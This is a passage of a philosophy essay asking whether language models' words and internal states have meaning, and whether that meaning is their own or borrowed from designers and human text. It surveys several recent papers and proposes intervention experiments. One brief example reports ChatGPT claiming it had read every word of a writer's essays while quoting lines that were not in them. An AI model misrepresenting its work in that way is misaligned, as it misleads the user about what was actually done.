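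If that is right, these states meet the use criterion better than most, because the model uses them for more than producing the corresponding words. But a state that makes a model likely to say "spider" could be about spiders or about the word "spider". To investigate, one could ask a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replace the state for "spider" with the state for "ant" while it works out the answer. If the answer changed from eight to six, the state would have done more than prepare the model to say a word. Even then, someone could argue that it stands for a position in a pattern of words, in which "spider" goes with "eight" and "ant" with "six". Whether the J-space makes a model conscious, as a workspace does on some theories of the brain, is a separate question, and answering it wouldn't by itself tell us what the states are about.

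### What would change people's minds?

Interventions can show that a network uses a state and, as the "black" and "mine" example suggests, can rule out some descriptions of it. Some people think an observer's choice determines what the state represents. They should be less confident if a simple map, found with one set of inputs, correctly predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs and in new tasks while equally simple rivals fail, because the observer would then have little left to choose. The failure on new names gave their view some support, but it counted against only one kind of map.

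If two incompatible descriptions of a trained network both passed all these tests, that would weaken the case that experiments can fix content. The turned board is a mild example, because the two descriptions disagree only about which end of the board is which. A much more serious example would be states that could be read equally well as an Othello board and as something with a different structure.

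Neither result would show whether the content was the system's own. If the trained corridor robot and the soldered one have identical circuits, they will respond the same way to every change we could make to R. Dretske distinguishes them by how they got their wiring, and interventions on R can't reveal that history.

Experiments on training can help show what a network's states stand for. Suppose we train one robot in a building where open doors let in light, and another where the light comes on only when the door is closed. If the first robot learns to drive when it detects light and the second when it detects darkness, the fact that driving then gets them through the door explains what both learned better than a tendency to approach light does. Someone who thinks that functions give states their content would count this as evidence of what the robots' states stand for. Searle could accept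 every measurement and still say that neither robot's states mean anything until a conscious person interprets them.

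## Whether meaning taken from designers and human text can belong to the system

Arguments about whether a language model's meaning is borrowed often fail to separate three claims: that the system's output has a public meaning, as an English sentence does; that some state inside the system has content; and that this content is original, or the system's own. Suppose experiments established that some state in the model stands for Paris. That would establish the second claim, but one could still argue that the content is borrowed, because the model got the word from things people wrote and its developers decided what to reward.

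The sentence "Paris is in France" has a public meaning when it appears in an atlas, but the atlas has no internal state that represents Paris and guides what the atlas does. A parrot that has learned to say "The door is open" has a brain, and presumably has states that are about seeds, hawks and its owner. Visitors can understand its words as English even if nothing in the parrot is about doors. So even if an animal's internal states have content of their own, that content may not include the public meaning of the sounds the animal makes.

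Much of the debate about language models concerns only public meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, ask whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when Anthropic's Claude produces it. They think it does, but leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by it.

### Intentions and the wrong bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words a language model produces have no literal meaning, because words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models lack.

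To support the premise about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a speaker, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so her intention decided what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, and "boot" already means different things in Toronto and London, so something about the speaker has to connect her words with one convention. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even without a conscious plan.

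Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing of this kind. A model's tokens often don't correspond to words, and the letters b-a-t get the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Models are trained to predict tokens, and a network of the same type could just as well process protein sequences. On this view, someone who learns from a chatbot that bats can fly is pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning attributed in this way "ersatz meaning", and think attributing it is often a good way to learn things.

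The point about b-a-t applies only to the vector a network starts with. Grindrod explains that a modern model then adjusts each vector according to the surrounding words, so that "bank" can have one vector in a text about rivers and another in a text about money. If one vector for "bat" leads a model to write about caves and another leads it to write about innings, the model has something close to the unconscious intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. They could still deny that the vector linked to caves is about animals, but the word's ambiguity would no longer be the reason.

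Stone and Stojnić reject the premise that meaning requires intentions. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has produced the word "bat" without intending to. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor never intended to give any.

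On their account, meaning depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and where that word came from. "Racket" is two words, one that came into English from Arabic through French and another that English speakers coined in imitation of a noise. Selection also explains why Sita said something false, since her brain selected the word for the animal. Her case therefore fits both accounts, while slips of the tongue support the selection account.

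Critics of chatbots also seem to rely on public meaning. In 2025, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read "every word" of her essays, and quoted lines that weren't in them. Calling this false assumes that the sentences made claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the sentences are false only under the interpretation that readers pretend is correct. But it would be strange to say the same about the doctor's message.

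### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases to ask what a word needs in order to refer to something. In the first, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's only source on Peano was a single mistaken sentence, so his one substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

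Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The strings in a model's training data have histories too. If reference depends on such a history within a community of speakers, and the model belongs to that community, then its words refer, whatever it has or hasn't experienced. This would answer sceptics who say that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone can't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy became a competent user of the screen, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano.

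Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Luke can refer to someone he knows almost nothing about, but deny that history alone is enough. As Saul Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor when calling the animal. To borrow a reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as others did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if such an intention is necessary, it must be simple enough for a small child to have. They leave open whether models can have it too, and don't claim to have proved that models belong to the community.

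Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's words might refer to things even if the model is no more a speaker than a photocopier is. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book and into a malfunctioning copier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them. Sentences that nobody has written before are harder to explain. A program that randomly replaces names in sentences with other names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program copies the name and keeps the structure of the original.

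A sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's new sentences inherit meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, in that it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on texts in English* would learn the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same output. They conclude that the model is sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, and not to intelligibility itself. But a photocopier would also treat pages in the two languages alike, and its copies would still differ in meaning. The example therefore does little to undermine the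 claim that the output inherits a public meaning from the text. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks the weights alone determine what the model's states are about.

In other cases, a model has no earlier use of a name to copy. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and give true facts about them under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre, though probably nobody had called him that before. The name might get its reference from the intentions of the developers, the user or the reader, but Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist would take the success of that explanation as evidence that the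 model really has intentions.

### Theories of language and theories of mind

Grindrod thinks that people have been applying the wrong kind of theory. He doubts that predicting words gives a model the world-involving functions that teleosemantic theories of mental content require. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to human feedback for these, but Grindrod answers that it is a fairly small step in building a model, and that it would be odd if such a step made the difference between meaning and no meaning. (It isn't obvious why a small step couldn't do that. A signature is a small part of a contract.)

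Grindrod's own argument starts from the fact that chatbots use language, which already has meaning before any particular speaker learns it. We should therefore be able to use a theory of linguistic content to determine whether chatbots use language meaningfully. He applies two theories. The first is Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes the "producers" of a name, who deal with its bearer and can add information about it, from the "consumers", who only pick up what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. The second is Ruth Millikan's account of language, in which a word has meaning because people have kept reproducing it for what it does between speakers and hearers. If a model produces a word partly because of that history, its word belongs to the same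 line of descent.

Evans thought a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, so Grindrod has to modify the theory. He also needs another way to settle which meaning of an ambiguous word a model has used. He mentions a proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that even if Millikan's theory applies to a model's words, it leaves open whether the model intentionally connects them with the world, so it can't justify ascribing mental properties to the model. That seems right, but it is hardly an objection to Grindrod, who was asking about public meaning. It would be an objection to someone who inferred that a model has thoughts because its words mean something.

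Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, do make a claim about internal states, and they deny that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although none exists. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass or one larger than a house, because they know how stamps are related to payment, letters and delivery. On this kind of view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts.

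If this is correct, we have to find out how a model's internal states are related to one another to tell whether it has meanings, and we can't do that by looking at its training task. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained only on text recover much of how colours are related, and that a few examples are then enough to match these relations to real colours. They think text can teach such relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as the moon's movements can teach us about gravity because gravity produced them.

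Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that one pattern of relations can fit many subjects. They use a logic gate as their example, but a case with far more relations makes the same point. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have written the same things about "water". Two models, each trained on one planet's texts, would have identical internal relations, but "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

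Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Their theory then explains how a model's states could have some content, while the history of the model's words explains which liquid those states are about.

### Derived meaning only

Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* grants language models only derived intentionality. The paper is mainly about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that an agent is responsible for what it does only if it can make commitments, and that making commitments requires states that have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks the same is true of a language model. Its training captures regularities in text rather than truth, and it selects among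 lines of reasoning by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, will reply that this describes the mechanism but leaves open what its states are about. Keshet answers that the right functions aren't enough unless the states also have meaning for the system. But the functionalist claims that the right functions would give them that meaning, so this answer mostly restates the disagreement.

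One of his examples is more useful because we can test it. He says a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises, later justify breaking one, and be unable to reconcile the two. If that's true of a given model, it is a good reason to deny that the model has committed itself to anything, but a weaker reason to deny that its states have content, since people contradict themselves too.

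### The parity argument

Many people would give a simpler reason for calling a model's meaning derived, which is that all of it came from outside. Dennett's survival robot, whose builders made it to serve its frozen owner, was meant to undermine this reason. We can put the argument in general terms:

1. If a meaning is derived whenever it comes from outside, then everyone whose purposes and words come from outside has only derived meaning.
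2. Human purposes and words come from evolution, upbringing and language.
3. At least some human thoughts have original meaning.
4. So an outside origin alone doesn't make a meaning derived.

Dennett himself rejects the third step and concludes that human meaning is derived too. Either way, the outside origin of a machine's meaning can't be what distinguishes it from a person's.

Dretske's reply that natural selection isn't an interpreter works for evolution but not for upbringing, because parents and teachers have thoughts. They teach a child what "promise" means and usually what to want as well. In Putnam's example, many adults can't tell elms from beeches but still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they rely on experts who can tell the trees apart. Part of what these adults mean therefore depends on other people even after they have learned the word.

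In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces her disagreement with Dennett to how he interprets nature's purposes. He thinks we understand natural design by treating it as if it were intentional, which always leaves some freedom of interpretation. Someone who agrees with him will find human purposes and a robot's purposes equally open to interpretation, while someone who thinks selection gives an organ a function regardless of how we interpret it can accept the parity argument and still say that both kinds of purpose are real.

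This argument is limited, however, because a photocopy's meaning also comes from outside, as a child's vocabulary does, and nobody thinks the photocopier has thoughts about the text it copies. Anyone who wants to keep the distinction between original and derived meaning has to find a difference between the child and the photocopier other than where the meaning came from. Choi defines what a system knows without regard to whether a programmer, training or evolution gave it its abilities.

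### Changing the purpose and caring about failure

A child from a family of doctors can decide to become a plumber. The corridor robot that keeps score can stop driving, but it can't decide that hitting doors is worth a point. A language model working on a task can change its plan and sometimes its intermediate goals, but training and the user's instructions largely determine what it is trying to do.

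This difference matters for deciding who is responsible for an action, but it matters less for content. A frog can't revise its purpose of eating, yet some of its states may still be about prey. The ability to change purposes isn't enough for content either, since a program could replace its goal at random every hour without any of its states being about anything.

Whether failure matters to the system is a better candidate. Unlike a thermometer, a system that maintains itself has something to lose. But Luke loses nothing by being wrong about Peano, and his belief is still false, so not every error has to harm the system. At most, a system may need some states whose errors matter to it, and the ability to use the same machinery for states whose errors don't.

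### If all the interpreters vanished

If everyone disappeared overnight, machines would keep running for as long as they had power. If the meaning of their states depended on people, we might expect that meaning to disappear when the people did.

Meaning can survive without interpreters and still be derived, as a book shows. Mandelkern and Linzen say that Luke's message means something whether or not anyone interprets it, and on a historical account a biography of Shakespeare in a deserted library still refers to him. But books are a standard example of derived meaning, and the biography's meaning can no longer affect anything there. If damp changes the birth year in the text from 1564 to 1584, nothing in the library will behave differently. So besides asking whether a system's meaning survives, we should ask whether anything the system does still depends on that meaning being right.

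Suppose a language model runs as an agent that keeps a server working. It reads a report on how full the disk is, writes a program to delete old files, runs it and checks the result. The night after everyone disappears, the report is out of date and wrongly shows a full disk. The agent deletes some files, sees that the reported figure hasn't changed, measures the disk directly and stops using the report.

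| | What still depends on the world | What depended on people |
|---|---|---|
| Book | Nothing it does | Its words' history, and all reading and correction |
| Corridor robot wired by an engineer | R follows the light | Any reason to count a lamp behind a closed door as an error |
| Corridor robot that keeps score | Whether it goes on driving depends on the door | The rule for scoring |
| Agent with tools | What it does next depends on the disk | Its task, its words' history and its power supply |

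The agent's state for "disk full" does well on this test. Nobody is left to read it, but it can still be wrong about the disk, and the agent can find this out. People chose the task, as they chose the robot's scoring rule, but if the agent keeps its own notes on the disk, a full disk would also interfere with the agent's own work. By contrast, its state for "Paris" is linked to the city through old texts, and nothing the agent does on the server will ever correct it. The same system could therefore have some content of its own and some that it has only borrowed.

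Suppose one person survives, and she can't tell elms from beeches. With the experts gone, her thoughts about elms also depend on the history of a word. If she can still think about elms, then having a historical connection can't be what stops the agent's state from being about Paris. A fairer objection is that she could take a field guide into the woods and learn to recognise an elm. The agent can do something similar with disks, but for Paris it would need a camera or some other contact with the city.

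Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that feeds a model random prompts, one of which happens to ask for a historical figure under an invented name. They judge that the name "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the name would refer to nobody, and once people had vanished, no one would be left to pretend that it referred to someone. Such cases won't decide between the theories, because each side judges them by the theory it already held.

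### What evidence could change

Experiments can provide evidence about the view that an agent only passes on what people wrote. Suppose we give an agent many documents that describe a door as open, and a camera that shows it closed. If one internal state follows the camera, guides the agent's plans and makes the agent correct its earlier reports, even though raters had rewarded agreement with the documents, that would be evidence against this view. If the state kept following the documents after the agent's robot had hit the door, that would be evidence for it.

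The invented name could also be used in another experiment. Lederman and Mahowald recommend training models on controlled texts, which would let researchers confirm that the name is new. Researchers could then replace the model's state for Robespierre with its state for Danton and ask where Marion Starlight was born. If the answer changed from Arras to Arcis-sur-Aube, and other answers changed to match, the model would be using the name for whomever that state represents. That would support the idea that the model itself gave the name its reference. The idea would be much less plausible if the model's answers about Marion Starlight became inconsistent once questions went beyond the original clues.

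Keshet's example of the promise needs a longer test, one that checks whether a system notices that it has contradicted itself, gives up one of the claims, and acts accordingly weeks later. If a system did this, Keshet would lose one of his reasons for denying that it makes commitments. He could still call its behaviour a simulation, and if he would say that about any behaviour, no experiment of this kind can settle the matter.

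The two models trained on Earth and Twin Earth would get the same results on every test, so we could tell them apart only from records of where their training texts came from. Mandelkern and Linzen would take those records to show that the models' words for "water" refer to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill could read the same records and say that most of the word's meaning is the same in both models.
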